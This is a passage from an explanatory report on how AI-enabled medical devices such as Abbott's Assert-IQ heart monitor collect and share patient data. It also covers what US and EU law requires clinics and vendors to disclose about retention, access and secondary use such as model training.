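# Patient data from AI-enabled medical devices: disclosure, access, retention and secondary use

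## What AI-enabled medical devices record and where the data go

An AI-enabled medical device is equipment or software with a medical purpose that uses a trained model to produce or interpret its output. Most of these devices read X-rays and other scans. Others monitor a patient's heart rhythm, breathing or glucose for months or years. The data they record are health data, and much of it goes to the vendor as well as the clinic. "Vendor" means the company that makes or runs the device or its software, and the subcontractors that store or process the device's data.

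These data raise four questions for the patient: what clinics and vendors should disclose about them, who may see them, how long anyone may keep them, and whether a use beyond the patient's own care needs separate consent. These questions predate AI, because hospitals have long used medical records for billing, audits and research. AI makes them more pressing because vendors build their products from patients' data. Vendors train a model on recordings from earlier patients, then need recordings from other patients to test it and still more to improve it.

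Regulation adds to the demand for patient data. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) expects AI-enabled devices to change during their working life, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026), a briefing for the US Congress. Under a 2022 law, a manufacturer can describe planned changes in advance and then make them without a new submission. Congress has also told the FDA to assess whether it needs new powers to monitor how these devices perform once clinics are using them. Updating a model and detecting when it has begun to fail both require patient data. Reuse therefore has a safety purpose as well as a commercial one, and a rule that stopped all of it would probably make devices somewhat less safe.

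### How many devices there are, and of what kind

The FDA's working definition covers stand-alone software, such as a program that reads scans, and software built into hardware. The Congressional Research Service put the number of authorised devices at about 1,450 in June 2026. The FDA updated its list on 4 September (*CDRH New*, 2026), and later that month Mesko (2026) counted 1,614 in *The Current State Of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. Radiology accounts for 1,230 of them, about three quarters, followed by cardiovascular devices with 154 and neurology with 76. The list covers authorised products, whether or not they are in use, and the FDA does not present it as exhaustive (MedTech Dive).

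Authorisation concerns a device's safety and effectiveness, including cybersecurity if the device connects to the internet. It does not determine what the vendor may later do with the data. Of the 1,614 devices, 1,553 came through the 510(k) route, in which the manufacturer shows that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on the market.

AI tools that record a consultation and draft the doctor's note are mostly not on the list. In the 21st Century Cures Act, Congress excluded several kinds of software from the legal definition of a device, including software for administrative support and software that serves as a patient record, and most of these tools fall under those exclusions. They still raise the same consent questions. A recording captures whatever the patient mentioned, including things no doctor would have written down, and the vendor may want to use it to improve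 the tool.

### The data trail of a heart monitor

The Assert-IQ is a small heart monitor made by the US company Abbott. A doctor inserts it under the skin of the left chest, for instance in a patient who faints without explanation or who may have atrial fibrillation (AF), an irregular heart rhythm. It lasts three or six years, depending on the model. Two documents show most of the route its data take. One is the privacy notice for the accompanying phone app, which Abbott (2022) wrote before the system had its current AI. The other is the summary that Abbott filed with the FDA to add that AI, which the agency cleared in September 2025. The summary is available on Innolitics, a website that republishes such filings.

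Software inside the implant analyzes the heart's electrical signal and records episodes that resemble AF or a pause in the heartbeat. It also records trends, including how much time the patient spends in AF and how physically active the patient is. A comparable monitor, Medtronic's LINQ II, lets patients trigger a recording when they feel a symptom, according to its FDA summary on Innolitics. Its record can therefore include when a patient felt dizzy as well as what the heart was doing.

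The implant sends its data by Bluetooth to the patient's phone, and the app forwards them over Wi-Fi or the mobile network to Merlin.net, Abbott's cloud service. The app sends information about the device with the heart data: model name, settings, times, crash reports and logs of the app's activity. The patient enters a date of birth and the implant's serial number when registering. The clinic adds a profile on Merlin.net, with optional fields for gender, race, preferred language and comments on the patient's condition. It may also enter an emergency contact, which puts a relative's name, telephone number and address into the vendor's system. Abbott requires the patient to get that person's permission first.

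Two neural networks in the cloud, one for AF and one for pauses, classify each episode the implant has flagged as a true or false detection. Merlin.net shows the clinician the episodes classed as true and removes the rest. In Abbott's tests, the AF model removed 81.0% of false episodes and kept 97.3% of true ones, while the pause model removed 90.6% and kept 99.2%. At that rate, clinicians would not see about 27 of every 1,000 true AF episodes the implant detects. This may matter little for care, since in a separate study with usable data from 135 patients, the system missed some AF episodes but still identified every patient who had AF. It matters more for access to the data, because the vendor's cloud receives more about the patient than the clinic sees. In the Innolitics copy of the summary, Abbott does not say whether it keeps the episodes it removes.

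Clinicians then review the remaining alerts and overrule some of them. Each correction gives the recording a label, which is valuable because this type of model learns from examples that people have labelled. Medtronic developed the AI for its monitors on more than a million heart recordings that professionals had judged, and the FDA summary of its algorithm on Innolitics refers to re-training on labelled data. But Medtronic does not describe using clinics' corrections to train its model, so this use is possible but not documented.

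Abbott stores the data in the United States or, for European clinics that choose it, on Microsoft's cloud servers in the EU. Its support staff, who may work from Sweden, the United States, Costa Rica or Malaysia, can access them. Abbott promises never to sell the data for its commercial benefit, but it shares them with affiliated companies for support, compliance and research. The clinic keeps its own record of the results. If an insurer pays for the monitoring, the clinic also sends it a claim, so the insurer has a record too.

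What Abbott may do with its copy depends on its legal role. Under European law, a controller decides why and how to use personal data, and a processor handles them on the controller's instructions. When the clinic monitors a patient's heart, the clinic is the controller and Abbott the processor. Abbott is itself a controller when it carries out its legal duties as a manufacturer and when it does research on data that no longer carry the patient's name. Both roles can apply to the same episode stored on the same server.

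Abbott does not clearly separate its legal duties from its research. It asks for explicit consent to use data for research where the law requires it, but it does not ask for consent to uses based on legal requirements. Those uses include safety monitoring, court orders and work to "research, develop and test medical devices, including new and existing features". Almost the same words appear among the research purposes, so a patient who refused the research consent would find it hard to work out which product development would still use their data.

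Under its general US notice for mobile apps, Medtronic may use patients' data to improve and develop products "with the authorization of your medical institution", or with the patient's explicit consent "if applicable". It de-identifies, aggregates or otherwise anonymises the data for this use. On this wording, a hospital's authorisation can be enough, and the patient may not be told.

The last step leads back to the model. Abbott tested its pause model on recordings from 1,498 patients at 504 US clinics and its AF model on recordings from 911 patients at 360 clinics. These were people who already had the implant for their own medical reasons, and Abbott selected them at random afterwards. It had trained the models on still other patients, whose number it does not give. Nor does it state in the summary what any of these patients knew or had agreed to. (The small study of 135 was different,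 since its patients had enrolled in a trial.)

Patients see much less of where their data go when the device is a hospital scanner. For example, Aidoc's First Read analyses chest X-rays and drafts preliminary text for the radiologist's report. The FDA granted it a "breakthrough" designation, which speeds up review but is not permission to sell, according to Imaging Technology News' *FDA Grants Breakthrough Device Designation for AI That Drafts Radiology Reports* (2026). With tools of this kind, the hospital takes the image, stores it in its own archive and sends a copy to the software, which may run on the hospital's computers or the vendor's. The patient installs no app and has no terms to accept. The vendor's contract with the hospital governs what the vendor may do with the image. Since three quarters of authorised devices are for radiology, this is probably the more common arrangement,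 and it is the one in which patients are least likely to learn that a vendor is involved.

### Terms for uses, data and consent

Direct care, also called primary use, is the use of a patient's data to diagnose, treat or monitor that patient, including the administration this requires. For example, it covers an alert about a pause in the heartbeat and the billing for it. Secondary use is any other use of the data, such as research, training a model or developing a product. The distinction depends on the purpose, so the same recording can be used for both.

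Data are identifiable when they point to a particular person, by name or through a combination of details. In pseudonymised data, a code replaces the name, but someone can still link the code back to the person. De-identified data have had identifying details removed or altered enough to meet a legal standard. The standards differ between HIPAA and the GDPR. HIPAA is the US law whose Privacy Rule governs health data held by providers, insurers and their contractors, and the GDPR is the European Union's general data protection law.

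Vendors do not always distinguish between these terms. Abbott tells patients that it uses "de-identify" and "pseudonymize" interchangeably. Its research data leave out names, addresses, phone numbers and email addresses, but may include the implant's serial number, the implant date, and the patient's age and place of residence. Patients enter the same serial number in the app with their date of birth, so Abbott, at least, seems able to link the research data back to individuals. "Pseudonymised" is therefore the more accurate term, and patients who read "de-identified" may well assume stronger protection.

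Rules on data use also differ in how they involve the patient. Notice means telling patients about a use without asking them to agree. Opt-in consent allows a use only if the patient has agreed to it, while an opt-out allows it unless the patient has objected. These two can produce very different results in the same population, because many people never respond, and silence counts as refusal under opt-in but as permission under an opt-out. Broad consent is a single agreement to a class of future uses not yet specified, such as "research to improve heart devices".

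Everyone who registers for Abbott's app taps "Accept" on the privacy notice, but the meaning of that tap depends on the country. Where the law requires explicit consent, Abbott treats the tap as consent to both the use of health data and their transfer to servers in the United States. Elsewhere, users only acknowledge the notice by tapping "Accept".

### When testing a product looked like care: the Royal Free and DeepMind

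The boundary between direct care and secondary use has already caused one large dispute. On 30 September 2015 the Royal Free, a National Health Service (NHS) trust that runs hospitals in London, signed an agreement for Google's AI company DeepMind to process about 1.6 million partial patient records. The records were identifiable and covered people who had come for treatment in the previous five years, according to Inside Privacy. They were for Streams, an app designed to alert clinicians to acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function. Streams applied a standard NHS formula to blood tests and contained no trained model, so it would not count as AI-enabled. But it was a registered medical device, according to ICT&health's *UK hospital receives slap on wrist after sharing data with DeepMind*, and the same problem could arise with any type of software.

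For the transfer, the trust relied on "implied consent for direct care", which means that patients who come for treatment are taken to agree that the people treating them can use their records. Clinicians would use Streams to treat patients, but the app was not yet in use. The National Data Guardian (2016), the official who advises the English health system on patient confidentiality, pointed out in a letter to the regulator that the trust had so far done only small-scale testing. Although testing may help later patients, it is not direct care for the patients whose records are used in it.

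The regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), came to a similar view in *Royal Free* (2017), finding that the trust had failed to comply with the Data Protection Act. The trust had not adequately informed patients, who "would not have reasonably expected" this use of their information. The ICO imposed no fine, though the law allowed one of up to £500,000. It asked the trust to establish a proper legal basis for the project, show how it would respect its duty of confidence in future trials, complete a privacy impact assessment and commission an audit.

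The Royal Free London replied that it had stayed in control of the data throughout, and that the National Data Guardian herself accepted the need for careful safety testing before clinicians rely on a new tool. DeepMind said it had acted only as a processor on the trust's instructions, but conceded that it had underestimated the complexity of the NHS. The trust's two points seem fair, but neither meets the objection, because a trust can control data without telling patients what is happening to their data, and testing a tool is not treatment even when the testing is necessary. The law firm A&O Shearman called DeepMind's involvement largely "a red herring", because most of the criticism would have applied equally if the hospital had built and tested the app itself. If that is right, keeping data away from technology companies would not have solved the problem.

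Andrew Prismall then sued Google and DeepMind for misuse of private information on behalf of every patient in the data set. He brought a representative action, in which one claimant stands for all who share the same interest. The High Court dismissed the claim in 2023, and the Court of Appeal upheld that decision on 11 December 2024 in *Prismall -v- Google UK Limited and another* (2024). The size of the class made the claim difficult. To show that 1.6 million people had the same interest, the claim had to leave out each person's individual circumstances, and *Representative actions for mis-use of private information* (Evans, 2024) describes how a claim reduced in this way may have no real prospect of success. Morrison Foerster's *All Class, No Action* explains that the judges found that not every member could realistically hope to establish a reasonable expectation of privacy in the records,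 or harm above a trivial level. The judges added that such a class claim is "always going to be very difficult to bring". The class recovered nothing, but the ruling did not affect the ICO's finding against the trust.

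## What patients must be told about the data today

The ICO faulted the Royal Free partly because patients did not know what was happening to their records. To do better, a hospital can tell patients both that AI has a part in their care and what happens to their data. These are separate disclosures, and a notice can make one without the other. A waiting-room sign about AI-assisted scan reading does not tell patients whether their scans leave the building. Abbott's 2022 app notice covers servers and recipients at length but omits the neural networks that now filter the heart recordings, because it predates them.

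Rules for medical devices deal almost entirely with the AI and how well it works, and most are addressed to manufacturers and clinicians. Patients depend on privacy law and, in the EU, on a law about connected products for information about their data.

### What device regulators expect

In June 2024, the US, Canadian and UK regulators agreed voluntary joint principles, which appear in the FDA's *Transparency for Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices* (2024). The principles recommend that manufacturers tell patients, including those who never operate the device themselves, about its purpose, performance, limitations and, where possible, how it reaches its output. They also recommend describing the training and test data, including any poorly represented groups of patients, which can help patients judge whether the model works for people like them. They do not cover where the patient's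 own recording goes, how long anyone keeps it or what else the vendor does with it.

The International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), where national regulators work out common approaches, goes into more detail. Its *Technical Framework for Artificial Intelligence Life Cycle Management* (2026), a draft dated 7 April, lists information that a device's labelling may need. The list covers the intended use and user, the patients the device suits, its measured performance overall and in subgroups, the data sets from testing before sale, and how to interpret the output. An entry on duration refers to how long someone should use the device, not how long the vendor keeps the data. The list is not exhaustive, so a manufacturer could add data flows, retention and reuse, but the list does not include them.

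The omission is odd because the same draft recommends so much data collection. It suggests that manufacturers monitor devices after sale, investigate cases where clinicians often override the output, and retrain models on what they learn. For devices built on language models, it suggests collecting users' prompts and the model's responses, "with privacy safeguards". It also says that a manufacturer retiring a device should explain the timetable and reasons to users and hospitals, and should retain data "for regulatory, legal and business reasons". A patient could learn that support for a device was ending without learning that the vendor would keep the recordings. The IMDRF addresses the draft to manufacturers and describes it as neither regulation nor guidance.

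The FDA published draft guidance on AI-enabled devices in January 2025 and had not finalised it by October 2026. The draft covers the user interface, risks and data systems over a device's whole life, with examples of the documentation to submit (Al-Faruque, 2025). On 1 October 2026 the FDA listed the final version among its top priorities for the next 12 months (Taylor, 2026). Even the final version will not oblige anyone to inform patients about data flows, retention or reuse, because FDA guidance gives recommendations and does not bind manufacturers. The FDA also plans draft guidance on generative AI. In August 2026 it sought comments on a discussion paper about devices that use it, with questions on risk assessment, evaluation before sale and monitoring afterwards (FDA, 2026).

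Under the EU's Medical Device Regulation, the manufacturer of an implant must supply a card that identifies it, along with warnings and its expected lifetime. For most implants, the manufacturer must also publish a summary of safety and clinical performance, with a version that patients can understand. The regulation does not require these documents to explain what happens to the implant's recordings.

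### The EU AI Act mostly informs clinics

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, sets extra requirements for "high-risk" systems. A medical device with AI counts as high-risk if device law requires an outside body to assess it before sale. Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* (2026) explains that the vast majority of these devices need such an assessment.

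These duties do not yet apply to devices. The EU's amendments to the Act took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). They postponed the start date for AI in regulated products such as medical devices from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

When the duties apply, most of the information will pass from the manufacturer to the clinic. Article 13 of the amended AI Act, reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), requires the manufacturer to give instructions to "deployers", meaning the hospitals and clinics that use the system. The instructions cover the system's purpose, accuracy and known risks and, when appropriate, the data sets used to develop it. Where relevant, they also explain how to collect and store the system's logs. The manufacturer and the clinic must each keep the logs they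 control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. A clinic that has to carry out a data protection impact assessment must use the manufacturer's information for it. These duties may well improve how hospitals handle patients' data, but hospitals do not have to pass any of this information on to patients.

Article 10 comes closest to addressing reuse. A company that trains a high-risk model must keep track of where its data came from and, for personal data, the original purpose of collection. If a vendor trained a model on recordings made to diagnose fainting, its data governance would have to take that original purpose into account. Regulators, but not patients, can request the company's technical documentation for ten years after the system goes on sale.

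Article 26(11) of the EU AI Act requires deployers to inform people that they are subject to a high-risk system, and Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions. Both apply only to uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment and credit scoring. Medical devices are high-risk under a different annex, so most of them trigger neither duty. Emergency triage is an exception because it also appears in Annex III. Article 50 requires that people know when they are interacting directly with an AI system. That would cover a chatbot that discusses symptoms, but probably not an implant or a program that reads scans.

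The duties that do cover devices may shrink before 2028. The amended AI Act lets the European Commission limit them where device law already has similar ones, according to CADE's *Council of the EU adopts AI simplification regulation under Omnibus VII*. Taylor Wessing notes that the Commission has also proposed making device law the main framework, with the AI Act applying only to a limited extent.

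### Whether patients must learn that AI is involved

No general US federal rule requires clinicians to disclose their use of AI, but some states do. Since September 2025, Texas Senate Bill 1188 has required practitioners who use AI for diagnosis to disclose this to their patients. Since January 2026, the Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act has also required providers to disclose AI used in relation to a health service or treatment. They must do so by the date of the first service or, in an emergency, as soon as reasonably possible.

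California's Assembly Bill 3030, in force since January 2025, is narrower and applies only when generative AI writes a message to a patient about clinical information. The message must carry a disclaimer and explain how to reach a human, unless a licensed provider has read and reviewed it. The networks that filter heart recordings don't write messages, so the law doesn't give Californians with heart monitors a right to be told about them. Neither state's disclosure rule requires the provider to explain what happens to the data.

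*Algorithmic Medicine and the Duty to Disclose* (Rodriguez, 2026), a note in the *Michigan Law Review*, argues for a wider duty. It opens with a patient whose trusted doctor says an MRI scan shows no tumour. Weeks later, the patient learns that an algorithm made the finding. Rodriguez writes that current law would not have required anyone to tell the patient. This claim is too broad now that Texas has its rules, but it probably still holds in many other states.

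The argument rests on *Canterbury v. Spence*, a 1972 decision by a federal appeals court. Under its standard, which many but not all states follow, a doctor must disclose what a reasonable patient would consider significant in deciding whether to accept treatment. Rodriguez argues that courts already treat who exercises medical judgment as relevant, for example when one surgeon replaces another, a trainee takes part or a hospital outsources the reading of a scan. If so, it should also matter that a machine shaped the diagnosis. The proposed rule would require doctors to acknowledge AI once it becomes a "meaningful participant" in diagnosis or treatment. They would not have to explain how the model works, and patients would not gain a veto over its use.

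One objection to disclosure is that medicine already relies on unannounced software to sharpen scans, calculate doses and flag abnormal blood results, and a patient told about all of it would struggle to pick out what mattered. Rodriguez partly accepts this by leaving out background tools, but it is hard to decide which tools count as background. A program that reorders a radiologist's worklist does not read any scans, yet it affects how long a patient waits for a result. Abbott's networks seem to warrant disclosure because they remove some episodes before a clinician sees them.

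The argument that doctors need not tell patients about AI, just as they need not announce a stethoscope, is weaker for data. A stethoscope needs no announcement partly because it sends nothing to its manufacturer. But the proposed rule would not ensure that patients learn where their data goes either, since a doctor could mention the AI without saying that the vendor has a copy of the scan.

Courts have applied consent law to secondary use at least once, in *Moore v. Regents of the University of California* (1990), which concerned a commercial cell line that researchers had developed from the cells of a man with leukaemia. The California Supreme Court held that a doctor must disclose research or financial interests that may affect their medical judgment. By the same reasoning, a doctor with a stake in an AI company that receives patients' scans might have to disclose that stake. The decision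 would help patients much less against a vendor that has no relationship with them.

### What a HIPAA notice can leave out

The main privacy document for US patients is the Notice of Privacy Practices, which HIPAA requires from most providers and insurers. A provider must normally give it to patients by their first appointment. The notice must describe how the provider may use and share health information for treatment, payment and "health care operations", with at least one example of each, and any other purposes for which it may share information without the patient's authorisation. It also covers the patient's rights, such as seeing and correcting the record, and how to complain.

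A notice can meet all these requirements and still reveal little about a device. It need not name the vendor, mention AI or state how long anyone keeps the data. "Health care operations" is a broad category that includes quality improvement and the creation of de-identified data. A hospital can illustrate it with an example about reviewing staff performance, without mentioning that it also turns scans into a de-identified data set. Once the data meet HIPAA's standard for de-identification, the Privacy Rule no longer covers them, and the hospital does not have to tell patients what happens to them next.

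The vendor's access to identifiable data can be just as hard for patients to spot. A company that handles data on a hospital's behalf is a "business associate" under HIPAA and does not have to issue its own notice. A hospital may also share data with a manufacturer without the patient's authorisation so that the company can monitor the quality, safety or effectiveness of an FDA-regulated product. The hospital's notice has to cover such sharing but can do so in general terms.

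Official templates encourage brief disclosures. The US health department's 2013 model notice covers research in one sentence: "We can use or share your information for health research." A patient might not realize from this that the researcher could be the company that made the device.

### What the GDPR requires

The GDPR requires more specific information. Article 13 applies when a controller collects data from the person concerned, and the EU's data protection authorities take this to include collection by sensors. The controller must identify itself and state its purposes and legal basis, the recipients or categories of recipient, any transfer outside the EU, and the storage period. If it wants to use the data for a new purpose, it must inform the person first. A hospital that wanted to train a model on its archive of identifiable scans would normally have to tell the patients beforehand,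 even if it did not need their consent.

Article 14 covers data that a controller obtains from someone else, such as scans that a vendor receives from a hospital and uses for its own research. The vendor must then give patients much the same information, plus the categories of data and their source, usually within a month. This duty does not apply where informing people would be impossible or take disproportionate effort, and the article mentions scientific research in particular. The vendor must still protect patients' interests, including by making the information public. A vendor with 100,000 coded scans and no addresses could probably rely on a page on its website, though few of those patients would have reason to visit it.

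Article 13 notices can also be vague. A hospital may list "categories of recipient", such as "IT service providers", instead of naming the vendor. Patients can usually get the names by formally requesting access, as the EU's Court of Justice held in 2023, but they have to know that they can ask. A controller that cannot give a storage period may give the criteria for deciding it, but the data protection authorities do not accept a bare statement that the controller keeps data as long as necessary for its purposes.

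Only controllers have these duties, so the clinic must tell the patient about the monitoring, and Abbott must tell the patient about its own research. A patient may need to read both notices to learn how one recording is used.

In most cases, neither notice has to mention AI. A controller must explain the logic of a decision only if the decision is fully automated and has legal or similarly significant effects. A clinician usually makes the final decision about treatment, so this requirement rarely applies to devices. It is more likely to apply when software removes a recorded heart episode before any clinician sees it, because no human takes part in that step.

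### The Data Act informs the buyer

The Data Act requires disclosure of details that a patient with a monitor might want to know. It has applied since 12 September 2025 and covers medical devices that collect data and can transmit it, according to the law firm Ropes & Gray (2025).

Article 3 of the Data Act, reproduced in Hannes Snellman's *Art. 3 Data Act*, sets out what a company must disclose before entering a contract. Anyone who sells, rents or leases a connected product must state the type, format and estimated volume of data it can generate, and whether it can do so continuously. They must also state whether the product can store data on the device or on a remote server, for how long, and how the user can retrieve or erase them. A company that provides a related digital service, such as the cloud service behind a monitor, must state how much product data it expects to obtain and how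 often, how long it will keep them, whether it expects to use them itself and for what purposes, and whether it intends to let third parties use them. If those purposes change, it should inform the user again.

These duties would address some of what Abbott leaves unclear, such as how long it keeps recordings and which product development they support. But the company must give the information to the "user", meaning the person or organisation that owns the product or has a right to use it. Ropes & Gray point out that when a hospital buys a device for its patients, the hospital is the user and the patients are only data subjects. The details then go to the hospital's purchasing staff, and Article 3 does not require the staff to pass them on to patients. The Act leaves the GDPR's duties in place, so patients must rely on the less detailed notices that the GDPR requires.

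The position is less clear for an implant. Patients can be users too, and someone with a monitor in their chest has a good claim to be one. But the clinic or hospital normally buys the implant, so the patient signs no purchase contract that would trigger the duty. The duty is more likely to apply to the app, because patients register for it themselves. If the app and the cloud behind it count as a related service that the patient contracts for, Abbott would have to provide the Article 3 information before the patient enters that contract. This need not be expensive, since the Act allows a seller to provide its product information through a web link or QR code.

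It is less clear whether the Act covers software that reads scans. The Act applies to products that generate data and to services connected with them. A program that a hospital buys separately and runs on images from another company's scanner may be neither. If so, Article 3 does not apply to such programs in radiology, the specialty that accounts for most AI-enabled devices.

### What vendors choose to publish

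Vendors can disclose more than the law requires, but the available audits suggest that they seldom do. In *A trustworthy AI reality-check*, Fehr and colleagues (2024) used public documents to score 14 radiology AI products authorised for sale in the EU on 55 questions, giving one point, half a point or none for each. The scores ranged from 6.4% to 60.9% of the maximum, with a median of 29.1%. The documents rarely covered consent or compliance with the GDPR. The sample was small and the researchers designed the questions themselves, but the choice of questions is unlikely to explain a median below a third.

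A larger US audit found a similar pattern. *Evaluating transparency in AI/ML model characteristics for FDA-reviewed medical devices* (2025) scored the public FDA summaries of 1,012 devices on 17 items, and the average was 3.3. The average rose by less than one point after the US, Canadian and UK regulators issued joint principles for good machine-learning practice in 2021, which suggests that voluntary principles have had only a modest effect. The items mainly concerned the model and the data used to build and test it, so patients could not have learned where their own recordings go even from a summary with a perfect score.

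### The heart monitor, fact by fact

The table shows how these rules apply to a patient with Abbott's Assert-IQ, assuming the clinic bought the implant and is therefore the "user" under the Data Act.

| What the patient might want to know | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| That AI filters episodes before the clinician sees them | Providers must disclose the use of AI in Texas. There is no general federal rule. | Usually no duty. The GDPR requires an explanation only if the filtering counts as a fully automated decision with significant effects. |
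| How often the AI is wrong | No duty to inform the patient, though Abbott's FDA summary is public. | Abbott must inform the clinic from August 2028 (AI Act). |
| What the implant records, and how often it sends data | The HIPAA notice need not cover this. | Abbott must inform the clinic (Data Act). |
| That Abbott receives the recordings | The HIPAA notice need not name Abbott. | The patient must learn the recipient or the category of recipient (GDPR). |
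| Whether the data leave the country | The HIPAA notice need not cover this. | The patient must learn of transfers outside the EU (GDPR). |
| How long Abbott keeps the recordings | The HIPAA notice need not cover this. | The patient must learn the period or the criteria for it (GDPR). The clinic must learn the period (Data Act). |
| Whether Abbott keeps the episodes that the AI removes | No specific rule. | No specific rule, though the GDPR's storage period should cover them if they remain personal data. |
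| Whether Abbott uses the recordings to improve its products | The HIPAA notice may cover this in general terms, or not at all if the data are de-identified. | The patient must learn this purpose if the data are personal, including pseudonymised data (GDPR). The clinic must learn of Abbott's intended uses (Data Act). |
| Whether an insurer receives a record | The HIPAA notice must describe sharing for payment. | The patient must learn the recipient or the category of recipient (GDPR). |

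## The view that de-identified data may be reused without asking

A US hospital can turn its scans into a de-identified data set and tell patients almost nothing about it. Device makers defend this freedom and would like to extend it. They argue that patients need protection from being recognised in the data, so once that risk is very small, a vendor should be free to train a model on a recording without asking the patient. HIPAA comes closer to this position than the other laws that govern reuse.

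### Why device makers want reuse without consent

AdvaMed, a trade association for medical device manufacturers, argued for this view in a February 2026 submission to the US health department. It says developers need data "rich enough to support meaningful scientific development" but de-identified enough to protect patients from wrongful disclosure or abuse. AdvaMed wants broader use of health data for research, provided the identifiers have been removed and the hospital follows HIPAA's other rules.

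Part of the argument concerns safety, because a model may do badly on patients who are missing from its training data. *Risk and liability in the deployment of AI systems for surgery* (Hashimoto, Marwaha and colleagues, 2026), a white paper for a surgeons' society, gives the example of a tool that predicts complications after an operation. Its developers trained it mainly on white patients, and it underestimates the risk for an African American patient. The example is only an illustration, but it shows why a vendor would want recordings from many hospitals and many kinds of patient. AdvaMed adds that health records are scattered across systems that do not work well together, and that common formats would produce "richer, more representative datasets".

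The argument also depends on the claim that most of the harms people fear from a leaked health record, such as an employer learning of a diagnosis, can happen only if someone knows whose record it is. A nameless chest X-ray among a million others reveals little about any one person. The vendor usually doesn't need the name, since the model is trained on the image and the radiologist's findings.

The remaining argument is that asking everyone is impractical. Two critics of the industry, Carter and Prictor (2024), state it most clearly in *An imaging company gave its patients' X-rays and CT scans*. They point out that if researchers ask 200,000 people for permission to use old medical records, most will not respond, so the sample will be small and biased, and the research may be useless. Besides the expense of postage and staff time, a consent requirement could leave a vendor with a less representative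 data set and a less safe device if the people who answer differ from those who don't.

AdvaMed also proposes a system of broad consent given in advance, "in parallel" with freer use of de-identified data. Patients would agree to contribute their data to a central repository, and researchers at different institutions could reuse it for later studies. The two proposals make sense together if the main difficulty is going back to former patients, because a clinic can ask new patients for consent when it records their data but cannot easily find everyone it scanned ten years ago.

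The argument that asking patients is impractical is much stronger for a hospital's archive of scans than for a device with an app. Everyone who registers for Abbott's heart monitor app already taps "Accept" on a privacy notice, so Abbott could ask about product development on the same screen with little extra effort. Some patients would refuse or ignore the question, so the problem of a biased sample would remain.

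### What HIPAA allows while data are identifiable

Under HIPAA, a hospital needs a patient's written authorisation to use or share identifiable health information unless an exception applies. The widest exception covers treatment, payment and health care operations. For example, a hospital that sends a chest X-ray to AI software for analysis is using the X-ray for treatment. A later check of how often the software missed fractures usually counts as health care operations.

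Studies whose main purpose is "generalizable knowledge", meaning findings intended to apply beyond the hospital's own work, count as research rather than operations and have their own conditions. AdvaMed complains that the two are hard to tell apart in product development, and that a hospital that misclassifies its work risks enforcement. The complaint seems fair, because testing a model on one hospital's patients can improve care there and also show the vendor how the model would perform elsewhere.

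A vendor that works for a hospital as a business associate may receive identifiable data under a contract and use them to serve the hospital, for example by reading its scans, but not for the vendor's own purposes. Developing a product to sell to other hospitals is generally the vendor's own purpose, so the vendor needs the patients' authorisation, a research exception or de-identified data.

De-identification is often the simplest of these options, but the vendor cannot decide on it alone. According to guidance from HHS, the US health department, a contractor may de-identify data on a hospital's behalf only as far as their agreement authorises it. Whether patients' scans become training data can therefore depend on one clause in a contract they never see.

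A separate exception for device safety would allow a cardiologist to report to the manufacturer that a monitor had missed an episode of atrial fibrillation. It is less clear whether the manufacturer could then retrain its model on the recording of that episode, since a better model makes patients safer but also helps sales.

HIPAA gives researchers two ways to use patient data without each patient's authorisation, which the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois described in *Dinerstein v. Google* (2020). In the first, an institutional review board (a research ethics committee) approves the use of identifiable records and waives the authorisation requirement. The board must find, among other things, that the risk to privacy is minimal and that the researchers could not practicably do the study without the waiver.

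The second route is a "limited data set". The hospital removes names, street addresses, record numbers, device serial numbers and other direct identifiers, but can leave in dates, towns and ZIP codes. The recipient must sign a data use agreement promising to safeguard the data and not to identify or contact the patients.

HIPAA also bans the sale of identifiable data without the patient's authorisation, and a limited data set still counts as identifiable unless it meets the de-identification standard. The definition of a sale includes payment in kind. A hospital that supplies data for research may charge only a reasonable fee to cover the cost of preparing and sending them.

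### Two ways to take data outside the Privacy Rule

None of these limits applies to de-identified data, which fall outside the Privacy Rule. HIPAA provides two methods of de-identification.

Under the Safe Harbor method, the hospital removes 18 kinds of identifier, including names, telephone numbers, record numbers, device serial numbers, full-face photographs and voice prints. It cuts dates down to the year, groups everyone aged 90 or over together, and removes any location smaller than a state except, in most areas, the first three digits of the ZIP code. It must also have no actual knowledge that someone could identify a patient from what is left.

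The other method is expert determination. A person with suitable statistical knowledge must find no more than a "very small" risk that the expected recipient could identify anyone, even by combining the data with other reasonably available information, and must document the analysis. This method is more flexible because the expert can approve a data set that keeps treatment dates or full ZIP codes, which AdvaMed says companies often want for product development. But it normally requires hiring an outside expert, whereas hospitals can usually apply Safe Harbor themselves.

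| | Limited data set | De-identified by Safe Harbor | De-identified by expert determination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment dates | Full dates can stay | Year only | Full dates can stay if the expert approves |
| Location | Town, state and ZIP code can stay | State and usually three digits of the ZIP code | More detail can stay if the expert approves |
| Permitted uses | Research, public health and health care operations | Any, as far as HIPAA is concerned | Any, as far as HIPAA is concerned |
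| Agreement with the recipient | Required | Not required | Not required |
| Sale for profit | Only with the patient's authorisation | Allowed | Allowed |

HHS acknowledges that both methods leave a risk of identification that is "very small" but "not zero". Estimates of this risk for scans and heart signals depend on experiments in tracing such data back to patients. If a hospital or its contractor identifies someone in de-identified data it holds, the Privacy Rule covers that person's information again.

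Whether the research data from Abbott's heart monitor count as de-identified depends on the exact standard. Safe Harbor would require Abbott to remove the implant's serial number, reduce the implant date to a year and delete any place of residence smaller than a state, apart from the partial ZIP code. Without these changes, Abbott would need an expert determination to treat the data as de-identified under HIPAA. The data would not qualify as a limited data set either, because they include the serial number.

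### What AdvaMed wants to change

AdvaMed finds these rules too restrictive and proposes new wording for two of them. One amendment would add "AI model development and validation" to the definition of health care operations. A hospital could then use identifiable records to build a model for delivering, managing or improving care, without authorisation or the steps that research requires. AdvaMed says this would cover only internal activities. That limit seems to come from the opening words of the existing definition, which confine operations to the hospital's own functions. The new wording does not specify whether a vendor that trained the model as the hospital's contractor could sell it to others.

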